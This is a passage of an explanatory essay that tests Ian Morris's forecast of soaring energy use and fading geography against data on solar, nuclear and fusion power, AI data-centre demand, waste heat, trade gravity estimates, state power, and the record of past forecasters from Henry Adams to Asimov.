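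The IEA expects something much nearer the slow end. Its scenario for reaching net-zero emissions by 2050, which works backwards from that climate target, has solar producing almost 32,000 terawatt-hours in 2050, or 3.7 terawatts on average. The agency's main scenario is less ambitious, though still a large change for the energy industry. Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035* reports that in this scenario solar panels would generate more electricity than coal plants by 2035. Evans (2026), in the Carbon Brief article *IEA*, reports that renewables would become the world's largest source of energy in the early 2040s. The disruption of shipping through the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, which the agency calls the largest energy shock in history, has given importing countries another reason to want power they can produce at home.

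Factory capacity limits solar power more tightly than sunlight does. Solar panels last about thirty years, so a world that ran on 630 terawatts of solar power would have to replace a thirtieth of its panels every year. It would need to install about 105 terawatts of capacity a year, measured in full sun, compared with the 0.6 or so installed worldwide in 2025. The American case, the smaller version of the forecast, needs about 3.7 terawatts a year, six times what the whole world installed. Existing factories could already make roughly twice as many panels as people buy. The American case is therefore a conceivable industrial project, if Americans wanted the energy.

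Nuclear power is growing again, though slowly. Investing News Network's *IEA Boosts Nuclear Outlook Amid Hormuz Energy Shock* (2026) reports that the IEA projects capacity of 592 gigawatts in 2035 and 886 in 2050, up from 420 in 2024. That is growth of 2.9 per cent a year. Nearly 90 gigawatts were under construction in July 2026, the most in more than 35 years. The United States has 94 large reactors and would need more than 7,000 to produce 22 terawatts of heat.

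Fusion has no such record to extrapolate. In 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California got 3.15 megajoules of energy from a fuel pellet after hitting it with 2.05 megajoules of laser light, but the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid. Révolution Énergétique says fusion is very unlikely to matter to the world's energy mix in the next few decades. AI might bring it sooner, as Hassabis hopes, but solar power already works, and the forecast needs fusion only if there isn't enough land for solar panels.

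### AI as a user and as a source of energy

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 17 per cent more than the year before, according to the IEA. Consumption by those built mainly for AI rose 50 per cent. Evans and Nam report that the Energy Institute's figure for all data centres is 788 terawatt-hours. The gap equals about three years of recent growth, so both estimates are too uncertain to rely on heavily.

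The latest forecast, in the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, is for data centres' consumption to double to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030. AI centres would cause about three quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. That consumption would be a heavy load for some local grids, but averaged over the year it is 0.11 terawatts, or 0.6 per cent of the energy the world uses today. Data centres' consumption would have to keep doubling every five years until the early 2090s for them to use 630 terawatts on their own.

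It is hard to guess whether they will, because two large effects oppose each other. The IEA finds that the energy AI uses for a given task has been falling at least tenfold a year. If AI answered every conventional internet search with a short text, it would use less than 4 terawatt-hours a year. But reasoning, video and agents can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text, and people are using them more.

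Supply is the nearer constraint. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists bottlenecks in gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and transmission lines, as well as in memory chips and advanced chip packaging. The memory shortage will probably last at least until the end of 2027. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70 per cent in 2025, so companies that hope to burn gas on site rather than wait for a grid connection now have to wait for turbines. They also have to build 30 to 70 per cent extra generating capacity to cover breakdowns and sudden swings in load. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* reports that a renewable power plant takes one to five years to complete, while transmission works can take three to five times longer.

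These delays have already had a measurable effect. The largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expects them to invest 75 per cent more in 2026, yet its central forecast of data-centre electricity use in 2030 has hardly changed since April 2025. This is good evidence for the gradualists' argument about weak links, at least over five years. It is weaker evidence about 2103, since manufacturers can build more factories to make transformers.

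AI uses energy, but for Morris's forecast to come true, AI or something else must also help people obtain it. There is little evidence that AI can do this. Grid operators use AI to spot failing equipment and to get more out of existing lines. In 2022 DeepMind trained a system that controlled the plasma in an experimental Swiss fusion reactor. The IEA estimates that proven uses of AI could save 13 exajoules a year by 2035, about 3 per cent of the energy that consumers use and more than three times what data centres would use in 2030. These savings would make people better off, but they would lower energy capture and so move Morris's index further from 1.3 million kilocalories.

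So far AI companies have done more for energy supply by buying power than by inventing ways to produce it. Technology companies have signed agreements linked to more than 40 gigawatts of small nuclear reactors, according to Investing News Network, and one data-centre operator has ordered the largest battery project ever by energy capacity. Many of those reactors may never open, but early buyers who will pay extra help any new source of power.

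The larger hope rests on the self-copying factories that Davidson and Hadshar describe. A solar panel takes roughly a year to produce the energy that went into making it. If robots did all the work and all the output went into making more panels, the panels would produce enough energy to double their number about once a year, which is also the pace Davidson and Hadshar estimate for a robot economy. Eleven doublings would then take eleven years instead of 29. Nobody has built a factory that runs this way, and mines, land and permits could slow it down. But this is the only way AI would make the forecast look likely for ten billion people, and it depends much more on robots than on language models.

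### Computing in orbit

Some companies want to avoid grids and permits by generating solar power in orbit. In a suitable orbit, a panel is almost always in sunlight and receives about 1,360 watts per square metre, nearly seven times the average in a sunny place on Earth. Such a panel needs few batteries and no transmission lines.

Cooling is harder, because a satellite has no air or water to carry heat away and can only radiate it. A flat radiator at room temperature radiates roughly 800 watts per square metre, counting both sides. A one-gigawatt data centre, typical of the largest AI sites now, would therefore need over a square kilometre of radiators as well as more than three square kilometres of solar panels.

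Musk suggested that launching a million tonnes of his proposed satellites a year, at 100 kilowatts per tonne, would add 100 gigawatts of computing annually. That is nearly as much power as all data centres are likely to use in 2030. At 100 tonnes a launch, a rocket would have to take off every 53 minutes. Hardware in orbit is far from that scale. The start-up Starcloud launched a single Nvidia data-centre chip in November 2025, and Google announced that month that it would launch two test satellites by early 2027. Google's researchers thought launch prices would have to fall to about $200 a kilogram before the cost of reaching orbit compared well with the cost of electricity on the ground, and that this would perhaps happen in the mid-2030s.

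Even at Musk's rate, reaching 630 terawatts would take 6,300 years. Capturing energy in orbit could matter a great deal to AI companies but supply little of what Morris's forecast needs this century, unless the rate kept doubling.

### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, whether it first drives a car or runs a chip. Over the Earth's 510 million square kilometres, 630 terawatts averages about 1.2 watts per square metre, compared with less than 0.04 for today's 19 terawatts.

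Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 3.9 watts per square metre, which by climate scientists' central estimate eventually warms the planet by about 3°C. By the same ratio, 1.2 watts would add about 0.9°C on top of any greenhouse warming, even if power stations emitted no carbon dioxide. The smaller version of the forecast, at 84 terawatts, would add little more than 0.1°C, and its effects would be mostly local. If Americans used 22 terawatts within the United States, the heating would average over 2 watts per square metre nationwide and far more in cities.

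Solar power is partly exempt from this limit because the sunlight would warm the Earth anyway. A panel adds heat only to the extent that it is darker than the ground it covers. The table assumes 200 watts of sunlight per square metre and a panel that reflects a tenth of it.

| Source of 40 watts of electricity | Extra heat |
|---|---|
| Panel on dark ground that reflects 15% of sunlight | 10 watts |
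| Panel on bright desert that reflects 35% | 50 watts |
| Nuclear or fusion plant that turns a third of its heat into electricity | 120 watts |

Solar panels add much less heat to the Earth on roofs and dark soil than in the desert, where the sunshine is best. All the energy released by fusion would add heat, however clean and abundant fusion might be. Computers in orbit avoid this problem because they radiate their heat into space.

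Waste heat would thus make the world uncomfortable if everyone used 1.3 million kilocalories, but it would not rule out that level of use. It would limit further growth much more firmly. At 4.6 per cent a year, energy use grows tenfold in about fifty years, so the same growth would bring waste heat to 12 watts per square metre by the 2150s. By the same rough ratio, that would cause about 9°C of warming if the heat came from nuclear or fusion plants.

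## Would geography and nations matter less?

Morris's claim that geography will stop meaning anything covers more than one kind of change. Distance could be less of an obstacle, and people could trade and work with the far side of the world almost as easily as with the next town. Natural advantages, such as fertile soil, a harbour or a seam of coal, could matter less to a society's wealth and power. Those who read the forecast as the end of nations add that states would lose authority over people and companies.

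Distance, natural conditions and states can each come to matter less without the others doing so. Steamships made long-distance transport cheaper in the nineteenth century, and European states used them to rule more of the world than before. Cheap shipping can even make natural advantages matter more. Iceland has no aluminium ore, but ships bring in the raw material so cheaply that the country can use power from its rivers and underground heat to run a large smelting industry. Saudi Arabia gets most of its drinking water from the sea, so rainfall matters less there than it did, but this has not weakened the Saudi state. When the western Roman Empire broke up, states lost authority even as long journeys became harder.

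### Change or abolition

Morris starts from the observation that new skills change which places have an advantage. In The Daily Beast, he writes that great rivers became all-important around 4000 BC, when people learned to organise irrigation, and that access to the Mediterranean mattered more by about 500 BC. Sailors could cross the Atlantic by 1500, but the Pacific, which is twice as wide, remained a barrier until about 1900. North America, with a coast on both oceans, then replaced Europe at the centre of the world economy. By 2000 the Pacific had in effect shrunk so much that East Asia was becoming a centre too.

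His article in Prospect adds an example about farmland rather than oceans. China's Han rulers considered the hot, wet valleys south of the Yangzi backward because nobody there could make them productive. After the dynasty fell in AD 220, farmers fleeing the chaos moved south and built rice paddies with huge yields. The valleys later fed China as it overtook the West, which had no land like them.

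In each of these cases, a new advantage replaced an old one, and location still mattered. Taken alone, they suggest that the next change will favour a new set of places.

A better argument that geography will stop mattering is that the past changes follow a trend. Each barrier was wider than the last, and the Pacific is the widest ocean. The changes have also come faster, at intervals of roughly 3,500, 2,000, 400 and 100 years. If the best location changed every decade, few societies would have time to build the ports and factories needed to use it. But this argument mostly concerns water, and it gives no reason to think that other differences between places will stop mattering.

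Geography can still matter when the greatest problems are global, although Morris suggests in Prospect that it loses meaning. Climate change affects everyone, but a metre of sea-level rise would threaten Bangladesh far more than Switzerland. Morris still used geography to explain much of Britain's past in his 2022 history, *Geography Is Destiny*. *Ian Morris on what big-picture history teaches us* (Wiblin and Harris, 2022) lists among its topics his view that Brexit was ten thousand years in the making, which implies that geography was still shaping politics in 2016.

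### The death of distance

Richard O'Brien, the chief economist of American Express Bank, gave his 1992 book on global finance the subtitle *The End of Geography*. He argued that a financial firm's location would matter much less once money moved electronically and governments opened their markets. Frances Cairncross of The Economist extended the idea to the whole economy in *The Death of Distance* (1997), which treats the falling cost of communication as probably the most important economic force of the next half-century. In *The World Is Flat* (2005), the newspaper columnist Thomas Friedman argued that fibre-optic cables and shared software had put workers in Bangalore into direct competition with Americans.

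Forecasts that communication would become much cheaper were right. In 1990 dollars, a three-minute call from New York to London cost about $245 in 1930 and $3 in 1990, and a video call now costs almost nothing. But cheap communication did not spread work evenly, and firms that could have put an office almost anywhere often chose to be near each other. London handled about 27 per cent of the world's currency trading in 1992 and about 38 per cent in 2025. Some traders pay to keep their computers in the same building as an exchange's, because even light takes nearly four thousandths of a second to travel from Chicago to New York. India's exports of services grew enormously, much as Friedman expected, but much of its software industry gathered in a few cities such as Bangalore and Hyderabad.

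Trade in goods allows a more exact test. Economists have found that trade between two countries follows a rule much like Newton's law of gravity, which they call the gravity equation:

trade = k × (size of A × size of B) ÷ distance^θ

Size usually means GDP, and k covers links such as a shared language, a common border or a colonial past. The exponent θ (theta) is the distance effect. If it were zero, countries would trade as much with distant partners as with near ones of the same size. If it is 1, doubling the distance halves the trade.

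*The Puzzling Persistence of the Distance Effect on Bilateral Trade* (Disdier and Head, 2006) collected 1,467 estimates of θ from 103 papers. The average was 0.91, and in all but one of the estimates, distance reduced trade. The average rose from about 0.68 for data from before 1970 to 0.93 for data since 1990, an increase of 37 per cent, whereas it should have fallen if distance were coming to matter less. The table shows what these averages imply for pairs of countries that differ only in how far apart they are.

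| Distance between the countries | Trade if θ = 0.68 (before 1970) | Trade if θ = 0.93 (since 1990) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 km | 100 | 100 |
| 2,000 km | 62 | 52 |
| 5,000 km | 33 | 22 |
| 10,000 km | 21 | 12 |

The increase remains when Disdier and Head allow for differences in the papers' methods and choice of countries. The increase is less certain than the effect itself, because only 188 of the estimates use data from before 1970 and most of the variation between estimates is unexplained.

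Disdier and Head cite a calculation by the economist Gene Grossman that the effect of distance on trade is about ten times larger than shipping costs would produce. Grossman suspected that people also trade less with distant countries because they know less about them and have less in common with them. Bernardo Blum and Avi Goldfarb supported this in 2006 with a study of websites, which cost nothing to ship. Americans visited more sites from nearby countries than from distant ones, but only for things that depend on taste, such as music and games. Distance made no measurable difference for software.

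If unfamiliarity is the main obstacle, AI could reduce it. When eBay introduced better machine translation in 2014, exports through the site to Spanish-speaking Latin America rose by about 11 per cent, according to Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues. With a θ of 0.9, the gravity equation would predict the same increase if the countries were about 11 per cent closer together. This was a real gain from a translator that was poor by present standards, but most of the effect of distance remained.

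The economist Yotov argues in *A simple solution to the distance puzzle in international trade* that the usual estimates miss much of the change because they compare foreign trade only with other foreign trade. Suppose a country buys 80 per cent of its goods at home, 15 per cent from near neighbours and 5 per cent from far away. Trade then becomes easier, and the shares change to 60, 30 and 10. Foreign trade has doubled, but the country still buys three times as much from its neighbours as from distant countries, so the standard equation gives the same θ. When Yotov compares foreign trade with domestic trade, the effect of distance falls steadily.

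This is a convincing answer to the puzzle. *The Persistence of the Distance Effect in Trade*, an undergraduate thesis (Dhanani, 2026), extends the older collection to 2,700 estimates and again finds no decline, but adding estimates cannot settle the matter if most of them leave out domestic trade. The two results are compatible because trade with all foreign countries has become easier, while nearby countries have kept their advantage over distant ones.

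Distance still matters a great deal on Yotov's measure, because most trade is domestic. Altman and Bastian (2026), in *DHL Global Connectedness Tracker March 2026*, estimate that 21 per cent of the value of the world's goods and services crossed a border in 2025, slightly less than the record of 22 per cent in 2008. They also combine 14 kinds of flow, including investment, phone calls and travel, into an index on which 100 per cent would mean that borders and distance had no effect. The world's score is about 25 per cent and has barely changed since 2022. Information flows are the most globalised and flows of people the least. About half of all international flows stay within a region roughly the size of a continent, three times the share they would expect if distance and other differences between countries did not matter.

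Longer trade distances seem to favour Morris, but they can also mean that a product comes from only a few places. Goods travelled an average of 5,010 kilometres in 2025, the longest distance on record, and DHL (2026) reports a record of 6,250 kilometres for new foreign investment projects. Semiconductors and other AI-related goods accounted for 42 per cent of the growth in goods trade in 2025, and buyers ordered chips from far away because they could not get them nearby. Taiwan's trade grew by 26 per cent in the first nine months of the year, and its average distance rose by 319 kilometres, one of the largest increases among major traders.

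### Where AI lives

In the early 2020s Taiwan made roughly nine tenths of the world's most advanced processor chips. TSMC, its leading manufacturer, still makes its newest generation of chips there. The island has no obvious natural advantage for this work. It has frequent earthquakes and imports more than nine tenths of its energy, and TSMC had to truck in water during a drought in 2021. Its advantages are decades of practice, a dense network of suppliers and a government that provided nearly half of TSMC's starting money in 1987.

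These advantages are hard to move. TSMC announced a factory in Arizona in May 2020 but did not begin volume production there until late 2024, even with large American subsidies and its own engineers. Taiwan also depends on other places. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, builds the machines that print the finest patterns on chips, and it gets their mirrors from Zeiss in Germany. South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need.

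Nature still matters at one point in this chain. Manufacturers melt silicon in crucibles of extremely pure quartz, most of which comes from mines around Spruce Pine, North Carolina. Hurricane Helene temporarily stopped the mining in 2024. Overall, chipmaking supports the claim that natural advantages matter less, but it is strong evidence against the claim that location matters less, because skill and equipment can keep an industry in one place as firmly as coalfields did.

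Companies have much more freedom over where to build data centres. A signal in optical fibre covers 10,000 kilometres in about a twentieth of a second. That delay hardly matters to someone who waits several seconds for an AI system's answer, and it matters even less for training a model. Older data centres gathered in northern Virginia partly because early internet networks met there, but developers of the largest AI sites look first for places where they can get a lot of power quickly. Musk's company put its Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis and installed gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi. OpenAI's first Stargate site is in Abilene, Texas, which has plenty of land, wind and gas.

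Distance hardly matters for this one industry, so local conditions matter more. A company that can serve the world from anywhere has good reason to seek the best place, as aluminium smelters do, and there are few such places. The IEA estimates that the United States used 45 per cent of the world's data-centre electricity in 2024, China 25 per cent and Europe 15 per cent. In 2025, researchers at the University of Oxford led by Zoe Hawkins counted only 32 countries with data centres specialised for AI. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found the same year that about three quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers they could identify was in the United States. Their list covered only a minority of the world's total and may omit undisclosed Chinese sites, but the gap is too wide for that to reverse the ranking.

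### Companies, citizens and states

The best-known argument that computers will undo the state is *The Sovereign Individual* (1997), by the investor James Dale Davidson and the former newspaper editor William Rees-Mogg. They argued that governments can tax farms and factories by force because these cannot be moved. When wealth consists of knowledge and encrypted digital money, its owners can move it wherever taxes are lowest, so governments have to compete for them. They expected nation states to lose most of their revenue and then their power.

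The forecast of digital money was impressive because it came twelve years before Bitcoin. The forecast about tax revenue has failed so far. The rich countries of the OECD collected an average of about a third of GDP in tax in the late 1990s and 34 per cent in 2024. Encrypted money has not put its owners beyond the reach of governments either, because they still live in places where they can be arrested. In 2022 American investigators arrested a couple in New York and seized bitcoin then worth $3.6 billion.

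Davidson and Rees-Mogg's reasoning implies that countries with large data centres will gain power over the wealth AI agents produce, while countries that only use AI will lose revenue. An agent's labour is hard to tax because it can work for a client in any country without a visa. A government that relies mostly on taxing wages would lose much of its revenue if companies replaced its workers with machines abroad. But the agent has to run somewhere, and a data centre that draws as much power as a city is easy to find and tax.

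A stronger argument that states will weaken rests on the power of AI companies. Anthropic chose who got Mythos Preview early, and so decided which organisations could repair their software first. Few governments can match what such companies spend. Xinhua reported in November that the European Commission plans to spend about €30 billion on seven AI "gigafactories", or large computing centres. That is less than a tenth of what the largest technology companies invested in 2025 alone. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said Europe would need at least €500 billion for its wider goal of technological sovereignty.

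On 29 September 2026, President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of safety commitments. The administration now uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The accord is weaker than a law because the commitments are voluntary and the companies hire the auditors themselves. According to Transformer, a publication on AI policy, three major proposals in Congress would let the government block dangerous models, but none had passed by early December.

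Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and companies have to comply. It had already put pressure on the Dutch government, which in 2019 let ASML's licence to sell one of its most advanced machines to China lapse before the machine had shipped. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia, a company worth trillions of dollars, could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the American government received a quarter of the revenue. China has used its near-monopoly on refining rare earths, metals that go into magnets and electronics, in much the same way. Because so few places make chips, the governments of those places have power over everyone else. They have less control over software. Chinese developers have kept releasing strong models despite the restrictions, and anyone can download them.

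Trade figures also show that political decisions can sharply change trade between countries while the distance between them stays the same. The share of the European Union's trade, investment and other flows that involves Russia has fallen by 74 per cent since the invasion of Ukraine. China supplied 22 per cent of American imports in 2017 and 9 per cent in the first nine months of 2025. But these figures overstate governments' control, because many goods that Americans buy from other countries contain Chinese parts. Altman and Bastian find no meaningful fall through 2024 in the Chinese-made share of what Americans consume.

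Governments also still do the negotiating, though they have settled little. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" on AI, but the columnist Catherine Thorbecke noted that he gave no details. The US Treasury secretary said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, which no company could have promised on behalf of an army. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

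Morris has his own reason to hope that states survive. He told Wiblin and Harris that strong governments have done more than anything else to reduce violent death. In his account, their founders were experts in violence who wanted their subjects to plough and pay taxes rather than kill each other, and who threatened worse violence to anyone who disobeyed. Davidson and Rees-Mogg also trace the state to force, but they mostly look forward to its decline. If Morris is right, a world without effective states would be dangerous, and closer to Nightfall than to a peaceful world where borders don't matter.

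Morris's theory of values points to another danger. He argues that societies tend to adopt whatever organisation lets them capture the most energy. In nineteenth-century Britain, he says, giving more people the vote helped the country make use of its new wealth. This reason for widening the vote depends on governments needing their people's work. A government whose machines did the producing, policing and fighting could be far stronger than any today and have less reason to listen to its citizens. AI could then make the state more important even as the nation, in the sense of the people who belong to it, mattered less.

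### What would free production from place

Cheap machine labour would remove one of the main reasons to make things far away. Suppose a product costs $100 to make in a rich country, including $30 in wages. If wages abroad come to $5 and shipping adds $5, importing it costs $80. Now suppose robots can do the work for $2 in either place. The product then costs $72 made at home and $77 imported, so the factory moves closer to its customers. Trade would shrink because producers no longer needed to seek out low wages, and an index like DHL's would show a decline in globalisation. A forecaster who expects geography to stop mattering should therefore not expect trade to keep growing.

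For this to happen, robots and the energy and materials they use would have to cost about the same everywhere. Very cheap energy could help with materials by making poor deposits worth mining. Typical copper ore is about 0.6 per cent copper, while ordinary rock contains roughly a hundredth as much. Getting a tonne of copper from ordinary rock would mean grinding some 17,000 tonnes of it. At 20 kilowatt-hours a tonne, the grinding alone would take about as much electricity as thirty American homes use in a year, and separating the copper would be harder than with ore. No mining company would consider it at today's prices. If energy and machinery became cheap enough, a country without copper mines might worry less about who owned them.

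Know-how would also have to spread. AI systems might eventually run a chip factory as well as TSMC's engineers do, and robots might build one in months instead of years. Until then, the machines that are supposed to make production possible anywhere will come from only a few places. Governments could keep it that way by refusing to allow exports of the equipment, and those that benefit most from the present arrangement would have the strongest motive to do so.

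If the energy comes from sunlight, land is the hardest difference between countries to remove. At 40 watts per square metre of panels, supplying Morris's 63 kilowatts per person would take nearly 1,600 square metres each. Australia has about 280,000 square metres of territory per person and Bangladesh has about 850, so Bangladesh would have to import almost half its energy even if panels covered the whole country. Fusion plants could be built in either country, if people learn to build them cheaply. A solar economy would have more in common than a fusion economy with the farming societies in Morris's book, which also got their energy from land and fought over it.

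## How did earlier forecasts of this kind turn out?

A century before Morris, the American historian Henry Adams used much the same method. He measured progress by energy, extended the trend and concluded that Americans in 2000 would find his time childlike. Other people expected the telegraph, aircraft or atomic power to end war or dissolve borders, and most of these forecasts are now old enough to check.

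### Adams and the doubling of coal power

Adams set out his reasoning in *A Law of Acceleration*, a chapter of his memoir dated 1904. He wrote that the useful power the world got from coal had doubled about every ten years between 1840 and 1900. Six doublings multiply a quantity by 64, but by his account each ton burned in 1900 gave three to four times the power it would have given sixty years earlier, so the tonnage should have risen between 16- and 21-fold. It rose roughly 16-fold, so his estimate was sound.

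Adams then assumed that the pace would last. An American living in 2000 would "know how to control unlimited power" and would see little difference between the nineteenth century and the fourth. Ten more doublings would have multiplied useful power by 1,024. The world's use of fossil fuels rose about 16-fold in the twentieth century. Even if engines and power stations became three times as efficient, useful power rose only about 48-fold, doubling every 18 years. Coal output rose only about sixfold, and oil and gas supplied most of the rest of the increase. Adams was right that new sources of energy would take over from old ones, but he overestimated the growth in useful power by a factor of about twenty.

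He underestimated how powerful weapons would become. He joked that bombs would double in force and number every ten years, which would have made them only about 17 times as powerful by 1945, the year of the first atomic bombs.

Adams's political predictions held up worst. Helen Thompson writes in *Is energy the god of progress?*, published by Engelsberg Ideas, that Adams linked the new energy to an American-led peace. After the United States helped settle the war between Russia and Japan in 1905, he thought "a true Roman pax was in sight" around the Atlantic. The European powers went to war in 1914. Thompson adds that he overlooked oil, which navies were beginning to burn instead of coal, and that electricity helped intensify the rivalry between Britain and Germany.

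Adams wrote that if the human mind behaved like a comet, it might swing into a new equilibrium or break up, and if it behaved like a plant, it would reach the limits of its growth. By 1910 he was arguing that civilisation was running down, as heat does under the second law of thermodynamics. Burich, in *Henry Adams, the Second Law of Thermodynamics, and the Course of History*, reports that most historians have taken this as a real attempt to apply physics to history, while a few think he was mocking the idea by carrying it to an absurd conclusion. Either way, within six years he had covered transformation, levelling off and collapse, so almost any outcome would fit one of his forecasts.

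Adams thought earlier writers had been far too timid. He blamed John Stuart Mill and two generations of followers for expecting growth to give way to a "stationary" economy. This is slightly unfair to Mill, who wrote in 1848 that the richest countries would very soon reach that state if invention stopped and capital no longer flowed abroad. But he did expect it eventually, and he thought rich countries had little need of more production. British income per person has risen about ninefold since 1848.

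### The telegraph, finance and the aeroplane

In 1815 British and American soldiers fought the Battle of New Orleans two weeks after their governments had signed a peace treaty, because the news had not arrived. People could reasonably hope that faster messages would prevent some wars. When the first telegraph cable crossed the Atlantic in 1858, Charles Briggs and Augustus Maverick wrote in *The Story of the Telegraph* that old prejudices and hostilities could not survive the telegraph. That cable failed within weeks, but a lasting one opened in 1866 and cut the time to send a message across the Atlantic from more than a week to minutes.

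Faster news could also start a war. In 1870 the Prussian leader Otto von Bismarck shortened a telegram about a meeting between his king and the French ambassador to make it read like an insult, and gave it to the newspapers. France declared war within a week.

The next argument for peace was economic. In *The Great Illusion* (1910), the journalist Norman Angell argued that conquest no longer paid, because rich countries depended on each other's credit. If a German army looted the Bank of England, the panic would ruin German banks too. Many readers thought Angell had called war impossible, but he had not. David Starr Jordan, the first president of Stanford University, came closer to that claim in 1913, when he wrote that the great European war would never come because bankers would not find the money for it.

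The bankers did panic in 1914, and the stock exchanges in London and New York closed for months. Governments then borrowed and printed money to fight for four years. Angell was largely right that even the winners would lose by the war. His mistake, if he made one, was to hope that governments would avoid war for that reason.

In 1898 Ivan Bloch, a Warsaw financier, argued that modern rifles and artillery would drive armies into trenches, and that a long stalemate would end in hunger and revolution. He concluded that a great war had become impossible except as suicide. A great war began in 1914, and the fighting on the Western Front and the revolutions in Russia and Germany looked much as he had described them.

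Guglielmo Marconi, a pioneer of radio, predicted in 1912 that wireless would make war impossible by making it ridiculous. In a 1944 newspaper column, George Orwell complained that writers kept repeating "the abolition of distance" and "the disappearance of frontiers", phrases already fashionable before 1914. He thought that modern inventions had increased nationalism and made travel harder. Before the First World War, people could cross most European borders without a passport. Radio, which was supposed to connect nations, had given each government a way to address its own people and jam foreign broadcasts.

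Orwell was right that a machine able to cross a border does not abolish it. His complaint about travel, written in the middle of a world war, is out of date, since airlines now carry about five billion passengers a year. But those passengers still need passports, and many need visas. Forecasters who predicted the death of distance in the 1990s also wrongly assumed that a technology able to cross borders, in their case the internet, would abolish them.

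### Atomic energy

The chemist Frederick Soddy had better evidence than most forecasters. Radium gives off heat for years without burning, so he inferred that atoms hold far more energy than any fuel. In *The Interpretation of Radium* (1909), he wrote that people who could release this energy might thaw the poles and turn deserts into gardens.

H. G. Wells based his novel *The World Set Free* (1914) on Soddy's book. In it, a scientist produces artificial radioactivity in 1933, atomic engines enter industry in 1953, and a war with atomic bombs in the 1950s leads the survivors to form a world government. Irène and Frédéric Joliot-Curie produced artificial radioactivity in 1934, and an American reactor first generated electricity in 1951. Wells's dates for the technology were remarkably close, given that no one knew how to release the energy when he wrote, but no world government formed.

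In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said that anyone expecting a source of power from transforming atoms was talking moonshine. Physicists in Chicago started the first reactor nine years later. Rutherford was describing the methods he knew, which used more energy than they released. He could not allow for nuclear fission, because nobody had discovered it yet.

Albert Einstein's forecast was almost the opposite of Soddy's. In a 1945 interview for The Atlantic, he said he did not expect atomic energy to be a great benefit for a long time, but he thought another war was certain as long as powerful nations remained sovereign. He wanted the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union to found a world government. He gave no date for the war, so his forecast can't be called wrong, but 81 years have passed without a third world war. The United Nations has grown from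 51 member states to 193, and none of them has given up control of its army to it.

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told a meeting of science writers that their children would have electricity "too cheap to meter". Defenders of nuclear power have often played down the phrase. *Too Cheap to Meter*, Wellock's history for the American nuclear regulator, concludes that Strauss did expect fission to bring a utopia in the foreseeable future, but was speaking for himself. Strauss had told the audience that a serious government body should not indulge in predictions, and a former commissioner recalled that nobody took his prediction very seriously.

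American households still pay for electricity by the kilowatt-hour, at about 17 cents each. Reactor fuel is cheap, but a power company also has to pay for the reactor and the wires, even when nobody uses the electricity.

The rest of Strauss's passage, reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Lewis Strauss*, has held up better. He expected fast and safe air travel, much longer lives and an end to great regional famines. Flying has become very safe. American life expectancy has risen from about 70 to 79 years, probably a smaller gain than he had in mind. Famines have become much rarer, though the deadliest on record began in China five years after he spoke. He was still closer to the truth than the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who wrote in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did.

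### What the systematic studies found

The famous cases suggest that people are better at predicting what technology will be able to do than what societies will do with it. But writers choose these cases because they make good stories. Holden Karnofsky therefore asked the research group Arb to score predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, three science-fiction writers who became famous for their stories, not for being right. Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* reports the results for predictions at least thirty years ahead.

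He gives one score for all predictions and another for those about technology alone. Subtracting the second from the first leaves predictions about how technology would affect the economy or culture. The table excludes ambiguous cases and near misses.

| Writer | Correct on technology alone | Correct on its economic or cultural effects |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
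| Heinlein | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |
| All three | 110 of 216 (51%) | 61 of 173 (35%) |

All three did better on technology. If ambiguous cases and near misses count as failures, the success rates drop to 42 and 31 per cent, and the gap narrows but remains. The gap might only mean that the social predictions were harder. Some predictions about machines were also badly wrong. Clarke expected robot explorers all over Mars by the early 1980s, and thought factories running on cheap fusion power might be extracting metals from seawater before 2000.

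Karnofsky considers the overall record respectable. Asimov predicted in 1964 that people would read documents on their phone screens, and that by 2014 only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars. Heinlein's record looks much worse, with one success among 17 difficult predictions. Karnofsky argues that recent AI forecasts involve far more work than these writers' casual remarks, and that even a 50 per cent success rate would be enough reason to take them seriously.

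Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, reviews much of the same literature and concludes, less cheerfully, that we can learn very little from it. Many old forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 was that "reliable" weather forecasts would arrive between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Forecasters also seldom said how confident they were, and anyone can score well by predicting easy things.

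Some of the forecasts he lists are precise enough to check. A 1980 forecast of the world's population in 2000 was 6.35 billion, within 3 per cent of the real figure. A 1967 forecast was for installed power in the European Economic Community to grow a hundredfold from 1970, to 370,000 megawatts in 2000. These figures make sense only for nuclear power, and the six countries that belonged to the Community in 1967 had about 90,000 megawatts of it in 2000. The population forecast followed a slow trend, while the nuclear forecast was based on a new industry continuing to multiply and was about four times the real figure.

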